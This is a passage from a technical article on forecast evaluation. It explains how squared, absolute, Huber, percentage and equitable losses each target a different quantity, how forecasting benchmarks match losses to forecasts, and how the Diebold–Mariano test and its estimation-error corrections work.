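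Choosing another member of the Huber family won't remove the dependence on the unit, because the target also depends on it. The evaluator has to state the threshold with its unit and convert it along with the data, so the Bureau's 3 °C becomes 5.4 °F. For log-cosh, the evaluator has to write the scale h explicitly, even when it equals 1.

### Comparing mean forecasts when the data are bad

An evaluator who wants forecasts of the mean may still consider Huber loss because some of the recorded outcomes are wrong. Taggart, Jack and colleagues tested this with two artificial forecasting systems. System A's errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. System B's errors have the same spread but mean 0.5, so its forecasts are too high on average. The evaluator has two years of daily cases and tests at the 5% level whether A is better. In a second version, each observation has a 3% chance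 of a spike that adds 5 to the recorded value.

| Loss | Chance of finding A better, correct data | Chance with spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 92% | 22% |
| Absolute error | 90% | 75% |
| Huber loss, δ = 1.5 | 92% | 70% |

With correct data, Huber loss detects the difference between the two systems as often as squared error does. With spikes, Huber loss keeps most of its power to detect it, while squared error loses most of its power. A spike raises the recorded value, which makes the system that forecasts too high look better on that day and cuts the expected difference in squared error from 0.25 to 0.10. Spikes also make the daily differences in squared error more variable, raising their standard deviation from 2.2 to 3.3 if the two systems' errors are independent. If spikes occurred on more than 5% of days, squared error would favour the worse system even with unlimited data.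 The same would happen at about 13% of days for Huber loss with this threshold and about 16% for absolute error.

The example favors Huber loss, though, because the errors are normal. All three losses then have the same target when the data are correct, so the evaluator gains robustness with no drawback. For the waiting times, the targets differ. With perfect records and δ = 1, the forecaster who reports the mean has an expected Huber loss of 0.365 and the forecaster who reports the median has 0.363, so the median forecaster wins a contest that was meant to find the best mean. Under log-cosh loss, the two are almost exactly tied, and more data would not correct either result.

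Now suppose a misplaced decimal point makes 1% of the recorded waits ten times too long. The table gives the optimal forecast under each loss. The true mean is still 1.

| Loss | Optimal forecast, correct records | Optimal forecast, 1% of records wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.693 | 0.702 |
| Huber loss, δ = 1 | 0.841 | 0.851 |
| Huber loss, δ = 4 | 0.993 | 1.023 |
| Squared error | 1.000 | 1.090 |

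The bad records move the target of squared error by 9%, but the target of Huber loss with δ = 1 is further from the truth because of the skewness. It would be closer only if more than about 1.6% of the records were wrong. Huber loss with δ = 4 does better than both, because few genuine waits exceed the forecast by 4 but many false ones do. Taggart, Jack and colleagues similarly justify their threshold of 1.5 on the grounds that most errors are smaller than that and the spikes are much larger.

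This works only when the false values are larger than the true extremes. An insurer's largest claims are real and contribute heavily to the average cost, but a cap that removes the influence of typing errors also removes the influence of those claims. Saleh and Saleh recommend log-cosh "whether or not outliers exist", because it gives equivalent estimates when there are none. That is fair for symmetric data, but log-cosh understates the mean of the waiting times by 15%, even though they contain no bad data.

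If the mean and median agree, absolute error is safe for comparing mean forecasts, but Huber loss may not be. In the earlier four-value example, the mean and median were both 0 but the Huber mean was −0.167. Huber loss is safe if each predictive distribution is symmetric and has finite variance.

The evaluator also has to fix the threshold δ before anyone sees the results. In the waiting-time comparison, the median forecaster wins for every threshold below 1.03 and the mean forecaster wins for every threshold above it, so an evaluator who can adjust δ afterwards can choose the winner.

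## What happens when the loss does not match the target

In the waiting-time contest, a mismatch between loss and target changed the average losses by only a few percent. In Gneiting's simulation, however, a mismatch ranked forecasters who ignore the data above one who knows the truth.

### A statistician, an optimist and a pessimist

The simulation generates a volatile daily asset value Y, the square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance σ². Each day's σ² is 0.05 plus 20% of the previous day's asset value plus 75% of the previous day's σ², so calm and turbulent periods alternate and σ² averages 1 in the long run. Given σ², Y has mean σ², and about 68% of outcomes fall below that mean.

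Gneiting compared three forecasters who each issued 100,000 one-day-ahead forecasts. The statistician knows σ² and forecasts it, the optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The comparison used squared error, absolute error, absolute percentage error |x − y|/y and relative error |x − y|/x. The last row of the table shows a fourth forecaster, who knows both σ² and the loss being used and issues the optimal forecast for that loss.

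| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Optimal forecast | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician wins only under squared error, which targets the mean she reports. The pessimist beats her under absolute error and absolute percentage error, and the optimist beats her under relative error.

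The pessimist only narrowly beats the statistician under absolute error. On a day with σ² = 1, the median of the asset value is 0.455. The statistician's forecast of 1 is above the median and has an expected absolute error of 0.968, while the pessimist's forecast of 0.05 is below it and has an expected absolute error of 0.962. A forecast of 0.455 would have an expected absolute error of 0.857.

Under absolute percentage error, the smallest outcomes dominate the average loss. When the outcome y is tiny, the loss from a forecast x is close to x/y, so each forecaster's loss is roughly proportional to her forecast. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, so her average loss is about 100 times as large too. The smallest of 100,000 asset values is typically about 10⁻¹⁰, and that single day adds 500,000 to the optimist's average. The expected loss is infinite for every positive forecast,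 because 1/Y has an infinite mean. The best strategy is to forecast as close to zero as possible. Gneiting's fourth forecaster says 10⁻¹⁰ every day and has an average error of 100%, far lower than anyone else's.

Relative error instead favors high forecasts, because it divides the absolute error by the forecast. A forecast that is too high cannot have a relative error above 1, while one that is too low can have an error of any size. Of the two constant forecasters, the optimist has a relative error of 4.35/5 = 0.87 and the pessimist has one of 0.96/0.05, or about 19. The optimal forecast under this loss is 2.366σ², more than twice the mean.

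So a forecaster who knows the distribution exactly should report σ², 0.455σ², nearly zero or 2.366σ², depending on the loss. The statistician did badly only because nobody told her which loss would be used.

### Percentage errors as weighted losses

Absolute percentage error is absolute error multiplied by 1/y. Gneiting proved a theorem that covers all such products. Let L be a consistent loss for some target, and let w(y) be a weight that is never negative and depends only on the outcome. If Y has density f, the expected weighted loss is

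E[w(Y) L(x, Y)] = ∫ w(y) L(x, y) f(y) dy.

If E[w(Y)] is finite, the expected weighted loss E[w(Y)L(x, Y)] equals E[w(Y)] times the expected value of L under a distribution with density proportional to w(y)f(y). The optimal forecast is therefore the target of that reweighted distribution. A weight that the forecaster knows before the outcome, such as last year's sales, does not change the optimal forecast, because it is constant when she makes the forecast.

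The total of several waiting times illustrates the effect. If the waits are independent and exponential with mean 1, the total of k waits has a density proportional to yᵏ⁻¹e⁻ʸ. After rescaling, dividing this density by y gives the density for k − 1 waits, and multiplying it by y gives the density for k + 1. The table shows the optimal forecasts for a total of three waits, which has mean 3 and median 2.674.

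| Loss | Weight | Reweighted distribution | Optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | three waits | 3 |
| Absolute error | 1 | three waits | 2.674 |
| Squared percentage error, (x − y)²/y² | 1/y² | one wait | 1 |
| Absolute percentage error | 1/y | two waits | 1.678 |
| Relative error | y | four waits | 3.672 |
| y(x − y)² | y | four waits | 4 |

The row for relative error needs a small rearrangement because that loss divides by the forecast, not the outcome. It can be written as y|1/x − 1/y|, which is absolute error on reciprocals with weight y. The median of the reciprocals is the reciprocal of the median, so the target is the median of the reweighted distribution. Gneiting used this result to correct some earlier figures. When Y is the square of a return that follows a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, a standard model for fat tails, Patton's simulations had put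 the optimal forecast under relative error at 3.10 times the variance, but the exact figure is 3.40.

Absolute percentage error fails for a single wait. The average of 1/Y is infinite, as it was for the asset value, so the best forecast under this loss is zero.

### Why percentage errors favour low forecasts

The derivative of the loss explains the direction of the bias. For absolute percentage error, the derivative with respect to the forecast is +1/y when the forecast is too high and −1/y when it is too low. At the median, the two cases are equally likely, but 1/y is larger when the forecast is too high because the outcome is smaller. The average derivative at the median is therefore positive, so a lower forecast has a smaller expected loss. This holds for any positive outcome that is not certain in advance, provided the average of 1/Y is finite.

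Even when the distribution is symmetric, absolute percentage error can favor a forecast far below the mean. Suppose demand will be 50 or 150 with equal probability, so that the mean is 100 and every number from 50 to 150 is a median. A forecast of 100 has an error of 100% in the first case and 33% in the second, an average of 67%. A forecast of 50 has errors of 0% and 67%, an average of 33%, so it scores much better.

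This matters more when the outcome is more uncertain relative to its size. If the logarithm of the outcome is normal with standard deviation s, weighting by 1/y shifts the mean of the logarithm down by s², and weighting by y shifts it up by s². The optimal forecasts are then the following multiples of the mean.

| s | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
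| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 1.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.956 | 0.874 | 1.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.687 | 1.133 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.223 | 1.649 |

A company that forecasts its total sales to within 10% can use percentage errors with little harm. At s = 0.5, about a third of outcomes miss the median by a factor of more than 1.65, and a planner who chooses the forecaster with the lowest percentage error would get one who understates average demand by 31%.

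Percentage errors have nevertheless been popular in business. In the 2007 survey cited at the start, 44% of respondents used them. Gneiting tabulates three older surveys, in which the share was 9% in 1982, 52% in 1995 and 45% in 2006. The share who used squared error fell from 27% to 6% between 1982 and 2006. He suggests that percentage errors appeal to businesses because they mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, which cannot be negative. Academics used them less. Of the 32 papers that scored forecasts in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 8 used absolute percentage error and 21 used squared error.

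*Forecasting Time Series*, a documentation page for the open-source forecasting package AutoGluon, includes two percentage errors as options but recommends against using either in practice. The results tables in *GIFT-Eval* (2024), a benchmark for general forecasting models, list absolute percentage error prominently. But *Morpheus-2.0* (2026), which describes a model tested on the same benchmark, puts percentage errors in an appendix.

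### What a fitted model recovers

Most forecasts now come from models, and modellers usually choose the parameters that give the smallest average loss on past data. The loss therefore determines what the model learns to forecast.

Suppose the outcome is Y = Xε, where X is a positive predictor, such as the length of a queue, and ε is exponential with mean 1 and independent of X. The mean of Y given X is X, and the median is 0.693X. The modeller fits a line through the origin, bX. Under squared error, the expected loss is

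E[(bX − Xε)²] = E[X²] × E[(b − ε)²] = E[X²] × (1 + (b − 1)²),

which is smallest at b = 1. Under absolute error it is

E|bX − Xε| = E[X] × E|b − ε| = E[X] × (b − 1 + 2e⁻ᵇ),

which is smallest at b = log 2 ≈ 0.693. Both calculations reduce to the contest over a single waiting time, because X factors out. Several other losses allow the same step.

| Loss used for fitting | Fitted slope with unlimited data |
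|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 |
| QLIKE | 1 |
| Absolute error | 0.693 |
| Squared error on logarithms | 0.561 |
| Asymmetric squared error (τ = 0.7) | 1.347 |
| Relative error | 1.678 |
| Absolute percentage error | 0 |

More data will not bring any of these slopes closer to 1. A modeller who knew that ε was exponential could divide the absolute-error slope by 0.693, but that correction would be wrong for any other skewed distribution.

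Huber loss is worse because the Huber mean of Y is not proportional to X. With δ = 1, it is 0.993X when X = 0.25 but 0.695X when X = 10, because the threshold is large compared with short waits and small compared with long ones. The slope of a line fitted through the origin therefore depends on how many short and long queues are in the data.

The mismatch matters less when the noise is added instead of multiplied. If Y = X + ε, where ε has mean 1 and median 0.693, a model with an intercept fitted by absolute error gets the slope right, and only its intercept differs from the mean's. With symmetric noise, squared and absolute error recover the same line, so simulations with normal errors won't reveal the problem.

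An M-estimator is any method that chooses parameters by minimising an average loss. Dimitriadis, Fissler and Ziegel (2022) proved in *Characterizing M-estimators* that, under certain conditions, such a method recovers the true parameters if and only if the loss is consistent for the target. The consistency must be strict to rule out ties.

One direction is easy. If a loss is consistent, the correct target has the smallest expected loss at each value of the predictors, so it also has the smallest expected loss on average over them. The other direction needs more assumptions:

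- The model is correct, meaning that exactly one set of parameters reproduces the target at every value of the predictors.
- By varying its parameters, the model can produce any possible forecast at any given value of the predictors, and the expected loss changes continuously with the parameters.
- The method must also work on subsets of the data selected by the predictors. Someone who studies income by years since graduation, for example, should get the same parameters from recent graduates alone.

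Suppose a loss recovers the true parameters on average, but at some predictor values a different parameter would have a lower expected loss. If the modeller restricted the data to those values, the method would fail. So the true parameters must minimise expected loss at each predictor value separately. Because the model can produce any forecast at each value, no other number can have a lower expected loss than the target, which is the definition of consistency.

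The theorem also implies that modellers cannot fit a model for expected shortfall or the mode by minimising a loss, because neither target has a strictly consistent loss of its own. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe this as the first formal version of an argument that researchers had previously relied on informally. As with elicitability in general, the conclusion holds only when the class of possible distributions is large enough.

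Some losses that recover the target use the data more efficiently than others. Navas notes that minimising any smooth, strictly consistent loss amounts to setting an average of the identification function to zero, with the weights h(x) from Osband's principle. In the queue example, minimising squared error means solving ΣX(bX − Y) = 0, so long queues have the most influence on the slope. Minimising QLIKE means solving Σ(b − Y/X) = 0, so the slope is the plain average of Y/X. If X is 1 or 10 with equal probability, the squared-error slope has almost twice the variance of the QLIKE slope, so the modeller needs about twice as much data for the same precision.

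The ranking of the fitted slopes 1 and 0.693 also depends on the loss used to compare them, since each is optimal under the loss used to fit it. *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025) makes the same point with two models of an asymmetric outcome, one of which has the lower absolute error and the other the lower squared error.

Retail forecasts show errors from both the target and imperfect training. In *Beyond Model Ranking*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 training losses on more than 60,000 series of product demand. For products that often sell nothing, models trained on squared error forecast too much and models trained on absolute error forecast too little. The low forecasts are expected because absolute error targets the median. The high forecasts can't come from the target, because a correct mean forecast has no bias on average. Nie and colleagues trace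 part of this bias to fitting one model to many unlike products. Training separately for each kind of product removed that part for the losses that target the mean.

### A wrong forecaster who wins, and how medians put her back

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, tested whether average losses recover a ranking known in advance. The failure time of each of 10,000 simulated products is the sum of three independent parts, with means of 3, 2 and 1 months. One forecaster, Lucy, knows only the distribution of the total. Muli knows the first part, and Hannah knows the first two. Penny and Omar also know the first two, but Penny thinks the last part averages half a month and Omar thinks it averages three months. Hannah should beat everyone, and Muli should beat Lucy.

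| Loss and forecast | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, means | 6.189 | 3.066 | 0.987 | 1.229 | 5.021 |
| Absolute error, means | 1.954 | 1.359 | 0.729 | 0.706 | 2.106 |
| Absolute error, medians | 1.939 | 1.335 | 0.686 | 0.754 | 1.330 |

When the forecasters report means and the evaluator uses absolute error, Penny beats Hannah. When they report medians instead, Hannah wins again.

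The last part of each lifetime is the exponential waiting time of the running example, so adding x to what the forecaster knows gives an expected absolute error of x − 1 + 2e⁻ˣ. Hannah adds the correct mean of 1, for an expected error of 0.736. Penny adds 0.5 and gets 0.713, because her mistake puts her below the median of 0.693 but closer to it than Hannah is. If both report medians, Hannah adds 0.693 and Penny 0.347, and the expected errors are 0.693 and 0.761. Absolute error ranks the forecasters correctly when they report medians, so the experiment does not show that it is a poor loss.

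The same paper covers a subtler mismatch, which arises when the evaluation ends before every product has failed. Taggart and colleagues tried the shortcut of scoring only the products that had failed after four months, about 21% of them. They used a loss for whole predictive distributions, and Penny again beat Hannah, with a loss of 0.237 against 0.315.

This follows from the theorem on weighted losses. Dropping cases according to their outcome is the same as giving them weight zero, so the optimal forecast depends only on the distribution of the remaining cases. In the waiting-time example, the true mean is 1, but the optimal forecast under squared error is 0.687 if the evaluator keeps only waits shorter than 2, and 3 if the evaluator keeps only waits longer than 2. Evaluating forecasts only on days with extreme weather, or only on quarters that turned out to be recessions, has the same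 problem.

For medians and other quantiles, a sound alternative is to cap both the forecast and the outcome at the end of the evaluation period and apply the quantile loss to the capped values. Nothing similar works for the mean. If every wait longer than 2 had lasted 1.5 longer, the mean would have been 1.2 instead of 1, but someone who stopped watching at 2 would have seen the same data. Taggart and his co-authors proved that the mean is not elicitable in this setting. This matters for services such as flood warnings that look only seven days ahead.

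### Rain forecasts that depend on the local climate

A loss can also have a target that nobody intended. Meteorologists have long wanted "equitable" losses, which give all constant forecasts the same expected loss when outcomes follow the local climate, so that a forecaster gets no credit for always saying "dry" in a desert. The best-known example today is SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space), which researchers use to compare rainfall forecasts from physical and machine-learning weather models.

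SEEPS sorts each day into dry (at most 0.2 mm), light or heavy. The border between light and heavy is set locally so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain. If p is the local share of dry days, the penalty is 1/(2p) for forecasting rain on a dry day and 1/(2(1 − p)) for forecasting a dry day when it rains, with a further penalty if the rain is heavy. The border between light and heavy has penalties of the same form. Where 80% of days are dry, the penalty is 2.5 for a missed rainy day and 0.625 for a false alarm. At each border, taken alone, the best policy is to forecast the wetter side whenever it is more likely than usual.

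In *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, Taggart and Loveday (2026) give the example of a day with a 40% chance of staying dry, a 50% chance of light rain and a 10% chance of heavy rain. The expected losses under SEEPS can be calculated from its penalties.

| Local share of dry days | Forecast dry | Forecast light | Forecast heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.643 | 0.881 | 1.254 |
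| 50% | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.940 |
| 80% | 2.250 | 1.000 | 0.732 |

The best forecast differs between the three climates even though the probabilities are the same in each. It is dry in the wet climate, light rain in the intermediate one and heavy rain in the dry one, although heavy rain has only a 10% chance.

Forecasts in millimetres change just as much. Taggart and Loveday considered a weather system crossing nine places with the same predictive distribution at each: mean 2.9 mm, median 2.5 mm and a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm. Under another equitable loss, the optimal forecast ranged from 11.6 mm in the driest place to 0 mm in the wettest. A developer could therefore improve a weather model's average SEEPS by tuning it to forecast too much rain in deserts and too little in rainforests.

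Taggart and Loveday found no theoretical justification for the claim, made by supporters of equitable losses, that these losses discourage biased forecasts. In their second experiment, the equitable forecasts varied more than the observed values, while mean forecasts varied less and came closer to the observed spread. Equitable losses are still defensible for users who want to know whether a day will be wetter than normal for the place. When users read forecasts as amounts of rain, Taggart and Loveday recommend deciding which behaviour to reward before choosing a loss. They make a case for forecasting the mean, partly because means add up over hours and across river catchments.

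### How benchmarks pair losses with forecasts

Developers train large time-series models on many series and then apply them to new ones without further fitting. These models have made matching the loss to the target a practical question for machine learning, and most of the benchmarks do this well. *t0* (2026) and *Morpheus-2.0* both describe the GIFT-Eval protocol, which uses the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to score the median forecast and an average of quantile losses to score the whole predictive distribution. MASE divides the absolute error by a number computed from past data. The forecaster knows this number in advance, so the target is still the median.

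Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, warn that different losses have different optimal forecasts and that mixing conflicting losses within a task makes the objective ambiguous. Their two losses, MASE and a scaled quantile loss at nine levels, do not conflict, because the quantile loss at the 50% level is the same as MASE. When the user selects MASE, AutoGluon replaces the mean forecast with the median but leaves the output column labelled "mean". The comparison is sound, but anyone who later reads that column as a mean will be misled.

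*Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) and *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) write the MASE formula with a divisor computed from the values to be forecast instead of from earlier ones. This may be only a slip of notation. If the formula is meant literally, though, the divisor depends on the outcome, and by the theorem on weighted losses the target is no longer the median.

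Not all time-series foundation models are trained to forecast the median. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the training losses of 18 of them.

| Training loss | Number of models | Examples | What the loss identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error and similar | 6 | TimesFM, Timer | mean |
| Quantile loss | 6 | Chronos-2, TiRex | median and other quantiles |
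| Likelihood and other losses for distributions | 6 | Moirai, Chronos | the whole distribution |

A model that reports means is at a disadvantage under MASE when the outcome is skewed. For the waiting times, reporting the mean instead of the median raises MASE by 6%. That is larger than the gap between some models, since *t0* has a MASE only 5.2% lower than that of a related model, t0-alpha.

In the survey, Wan and colleagues say that squared error and its "robust surrogates" identify the mean, but Huber loss is such a surrogate, and for skewed outcomes its target is the Huber mean. They also say that one can read the mean, the median or any quantile from a model trained by likelihood, which is right only if the model's family of distributions can fit the data. Many AutoGluon models use a Student's t-distribution by default. It is symmetric, so its mean and median are equal, and for a skewed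 outcome at least one of them must be wrong. The user's choice of loss usually doesn't change this, because AutoGluon uses it to select and combine models, not to train each one.

Outright mismatches still occur. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* defines mean squared error using the predicted median as the forecast. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) does the reverse and computes MASE on the mean prediction. On TSLib, a collection of older test series, *Kairos* (2025) follows the custom of reporting both squared and absolute error for the same forecast, although one forecast can't be optimal for both if the outcome is skewed. When outcomes are usually zero, as in the rainfall data of *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026), a model's MASE can equal that of a forecast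 that always predicts no rain.

The loss can also fail to match how the forecast is used. Wan and colleagues found that large time-series models gave nearly flat forecasts of hourly returns for 1,000 American shares. Much of that flatness is correct. If only 1% of the variance of returns is predictable, a perfect mean forecast has only a tenth of their standard deviation. But an investor who buys the shares with the highest forecasts cares about their order, which squared error does not directly measure. Training on the correlation between forecasts and returns improved the order but produced forecasts that varied over 20 times as much as the returns. Wan and colleagues therefore combine correlation with squared error, which keeps the forecasts about as variable as the returns. Those forecasts can help rank shares, but they are far too variable to be mean forecasts. At a correlation of 0.1,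 a forecast that varies as much as the outcome has a mean squared error 80% higher than a flat one.

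## Testing whether one forecast really beats another

Benchmarks rank forecasters by their average loss over a limited number of cases, so the order can be due to chance even when the loss suits the target. For the waiting times, the forecast of 1 has a lower average squared error than the forecast of 0.693 whenever the average wait exceeds 0.847, the midpoint between them. Over five waits, that happens only 58% of the time. The median forecast of 0.693 scores better the other 42% of the time, although its expected squared error is higher. A statistical test compares the gap in average loss with the gaps that chance alone would produce.

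### The Diebold–Mariano test

The standard test comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. For forecasters A and B, the evaluator

1. computes the loss difference dₜ = L(xₜ, yₜ) for A minus L(xₜ, yₜ) for B in each case t,
2. averages the n differences to get d̄,
3. estimates their long-run standard deviation s, which allows for correlation between nearby cases, and
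4. computes DM = √n × d̄/s and compares it with the standard normal distribution.

If the two forecasters have equal expected loss, DM falls outside ±1.96 in about 5% of large samples. A value above 1.96 is evidence that B is better, and a value below −1.96 is evidence that A is better.

The estimate of s² is γ₀ + 2(w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + …), where γⱼ is the covariance between loss differences j cases apart and the weights w shrink to zero as j grows. These covariances matter because one unexpected event can cause errors in several overlapping forecasts. Suppose neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. The variance of the average difference is then three times what it would be if the cases were independent, so 400 cases give about as much information as 133 independent ones.

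The evaluator can use any loss. Diebold and Mariano stress that it need not be quadratic or even symmetric, and that the forecast errors need not be normal or average zero. This generality is useful, but it means that a significant result is no evidence that the loss suits the target, as the waiting-times comparison shows. With 400 independent cases, the expected statistic is roughly 20 times the mean loss difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

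| Loss | Better forecast | Mean loss difference | Standard deviation | Expected statistic, 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 0.094 | 0.614 | 3.1 |
| Absolute error | 0.693 | 0.043 | 0.290 | 2.9 |

In most samples of this size, both tests reject equal accuracy, but in opposite directions. More data strengthens the disagreement, since the expected test statistics double with 1,600 cases. Both tests are correct, because each identifies the forecast with the lower expected loss under its own loss function.

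### When the standard error is wrong

Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* that estimates of the long-run variance tend to be too low when the dependence is strong and the sample is short. The test then rejects too often.

The test instead rejects too rarely when one forecaster is better in some periods and worse in others. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that if the mean of the loss difference changes over time, the rate of false rejections tends to zero as the sample grows. The test also becomes worse at detecting real differences, because the estimated variance includes the changes in the mean as well as the noise.

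The Diebold–Mariano test fails more drastically on forecasts of rare events. Suppose two forecasters issue intervals meant to contain nearly every outcome, and the loss adds the interval's width to a penalty for each miss. If no outcome misses either interval, each loss difference is a difference in width. With constant widths, the standard error is zero and the test overwhelmingly favours the narrower interval, even if its rare misses would make it worse in the long run. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that when each case has probability p of a miss, the test declares the favoured forecast better with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ, whether or not it is better. For 100 cases and a miss rate of one in a thousand, that is at least 90%. Any test that controls its error rate exactly would have almost no power on the same data, so the Diebold–Mariano test's extra rejections are mistakes.

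### The derivative of the loss returns

Diebold and Mariano take the forecasts as given. When a model produces them, its parameters contain estimation error, and a different sample would have led to different forecasts. *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability* (West, 1996) shows how to account for this error when comparing models at the parameter values they would reach with unlimited data.

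Suppose a modeller estimates a parameter from R past cases and then forecasts P new ones. Let β be the ideal value and b her estimate. For b close to β,

average loss at b ≈ average loss at β + F × (b − β),

where F is the slope of the expected loss at β. The parameter affects the loss only through the forecast x, so by the chain rule

F = E[score of the loss × ∂x/∂β].

The test statistic multiplies the average loss by √P, while b − β shrinks like 1/√R. Estimation error therefore adds a term of size F√(P/R), which does not disappear when R and P grow together. If the modeller estimates the parameter once and compares her forecasts with a rival's that need no estimation, the correct variance is

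S + (P/R) × F² × V,

where S is the long-run variance of the loss differences and V is R times the variance of b. When she updates the estimate as new data arrive, West's formula also has a term for the covariance between the loss differences and the estimation error.

The correction is negligible if P is small relative to R. It also vanishes if F is zero, which happens whenever the modeller fits and evaluates the model with the same loss. The ideal parameter β minimises the expected fitting loss, so the slope of that expected loss at β is zero. This is the zero-mean condition again, with each score now weighted by the sensitivity of the forecast to the parameter. The model doesn't have to be correct, because the argument requires only that β minimises the expected loss.

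This protection generally doesn't apply to a model fitted by least squares but judged by absolute error. Least squares makes the average of (x − Y) × ∂x/∂β zero, but under absolute error the protection requires the average of ±1 × ∂x/∂β to be zero. For a constant forecast, ∂x/∂β is 1, so F is the average absolute-error score at the mean, and for the waiting times F is 0.264.

Suppose the modeller forecasts the average of R past waits, while her rival always forecasts 0.415. Forecasts of 0.415 and the true mean, 1, have the same expected absolute error, so the null hypothesis of equal accuracy is true at the ideal parameter. Here S = 0.276, F² = 0.070 and V = 1. The table shows how leaving out the correction affects the test.

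| New cases per case used for fitting, P/R | Correct standard error relative to the uncorrected one | False rejections in a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 1.12 | 8.0% |
| 4 | 1.42 | 16.7% |

Under squared error, the modeller's F would be zero and the uncorrected standard error would be right for every ratio. The correction can also lower the standard error. If she re-estimated the mean after every wait, then with P = R the covariance term would outweigh the other term, and the uncorrected standard error would be about 4% too large.

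F can be zero even when the model is fitted with one loss and evaluated with another, if both losses have the same target. For example, least squares and QLIKE both target the mean. If a model fitted by least squares is correct, the derivative of QLIKE with respect to the forecast averages zero at every value of the predictors, so F is zero. If the model is wrong, the derivative may average zero only overall or not at all, and F generally isn't zero. F is also zero under absolute error if the least-squares model is correct and the outcome's distribution given the predictors is symmetric.

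The survey *Advances in Forecast Evaluation* (Clark and McCracken, 2011) calls estimating by least squares and evaluating by squared error the canonical case. *Predictive Ability With Cointegrated Variables* (Corradi, Swanson and Olivetti, 2001) found that the standard test remains valid for cointegrated series, which wander without a fixed level but keep a stable relation to one another, if the loss is squared error or P grows more slowly than R. For these series, under other losses and with P and R growing in proportion, even West's corrected statistic is not guaranteed to be normally distributed.

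### Losses with kinks

West assumed a smooth loss, which excludes absolute error and the quantile loss. McCracken relaxed this assumption in 2000. Clark and McCracken explain that he defined F as the derivative of the expected loss instead of the expected derivative of the loss, so only the expected loss has to be smooth. For example, |x − y| has a kink, but its expected value for the waiting times, x − 1 + 2e⁻ˣ, is differentiable everywhere.

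For absolute error and continuous outcomes, the two definitions give the same number, but they differ for losses that jump. One such loss is 1 when a forecast misses by more than half an hour and 0 otherwise. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the expected derivative would imply that estimation error never matters. But raising a forecast of 1 hour slightly changes the share of misses. The expected loss has a slope of 0.383 at 1 hour, which McCracken's definition captures.

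Quantile models can avoid the correction by using the same loss throughout. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) uses the quantile loss to fit its models, choose their settings and evaluate them, as Giacomini and Komunjer advised in 2005. It also evaluates them on data not used to choose the settings. A model chosen by searching over many settings looks better on the data used for the search than it will on new data, even when the same loss is used throughout.

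### Machine-learned forecasts

Estimation error is harder to handle with flexible learning algorithms, because it may shrink more slowly than 1/√R. If it shrinks like R to the power −¼ and P = R, for instance, the term √P × F × error grows with the sample. According to *Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts* (2026), learning error can then produce spurious evidence that one forecast is better, even on data the algorithm has never seen. This can happen when the loss used to judge a forecast differs from the training loss, as when an investor uses portfolio performance to judge forecasts of how shares move together.

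Escanciano and Parra (2026) had covered the case in which F is zero and the algorithm learns fast enough. The orthogonal method deals with a nonzero F by correcting the loss so that small learning errors have no first-order effect on its mean. The running example shows how such a correction can work. For a forecast b trained on squared error and judged by absolute error, replace |b − Y| with

|b − Y| − 0.264 × (b − Y).

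The added term averages zero at b = 1, so the expected loss there is unchanged. But the slope of the expected loss is now 0.264 − 0.264 = 0, so an estimate slightly above or below 1 hardly affects the comparison. In practice the evaluator also has to estimate the 0.264. The paper proves that the approach works even if the forecaster retrains at every date, provided the data and the speed of learning meet certain conditions.

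### When one model contains the other

West's formula also fails when one model is a special case of the other. Suppose an economist tests whether advertising helps predict consumer spending by adding it to a model that uses only past spending. If advertising is useless, its ideal coefficient is zero, and the two models make identical forecasts at their ideal parameters. Every loss difference is then zero, so the variance of the differences is zero too. The numerator and denominator of the test statistic therefore both tend to zero.

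McCracken (1999), in *Asymptotics for Out of Sample Tests of Causality*, showed that the test statistic has a non-normal distribution when one model contains the other, and supplied tables of critical values. He noted that Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee had used normal tables for such a comparison in their 1980 study of advertising. The problem is common because many economic hypotheses, such as the claim that nothing predicts changes in exchange rates, are tested by comparing a small model with a larger one that contains it.

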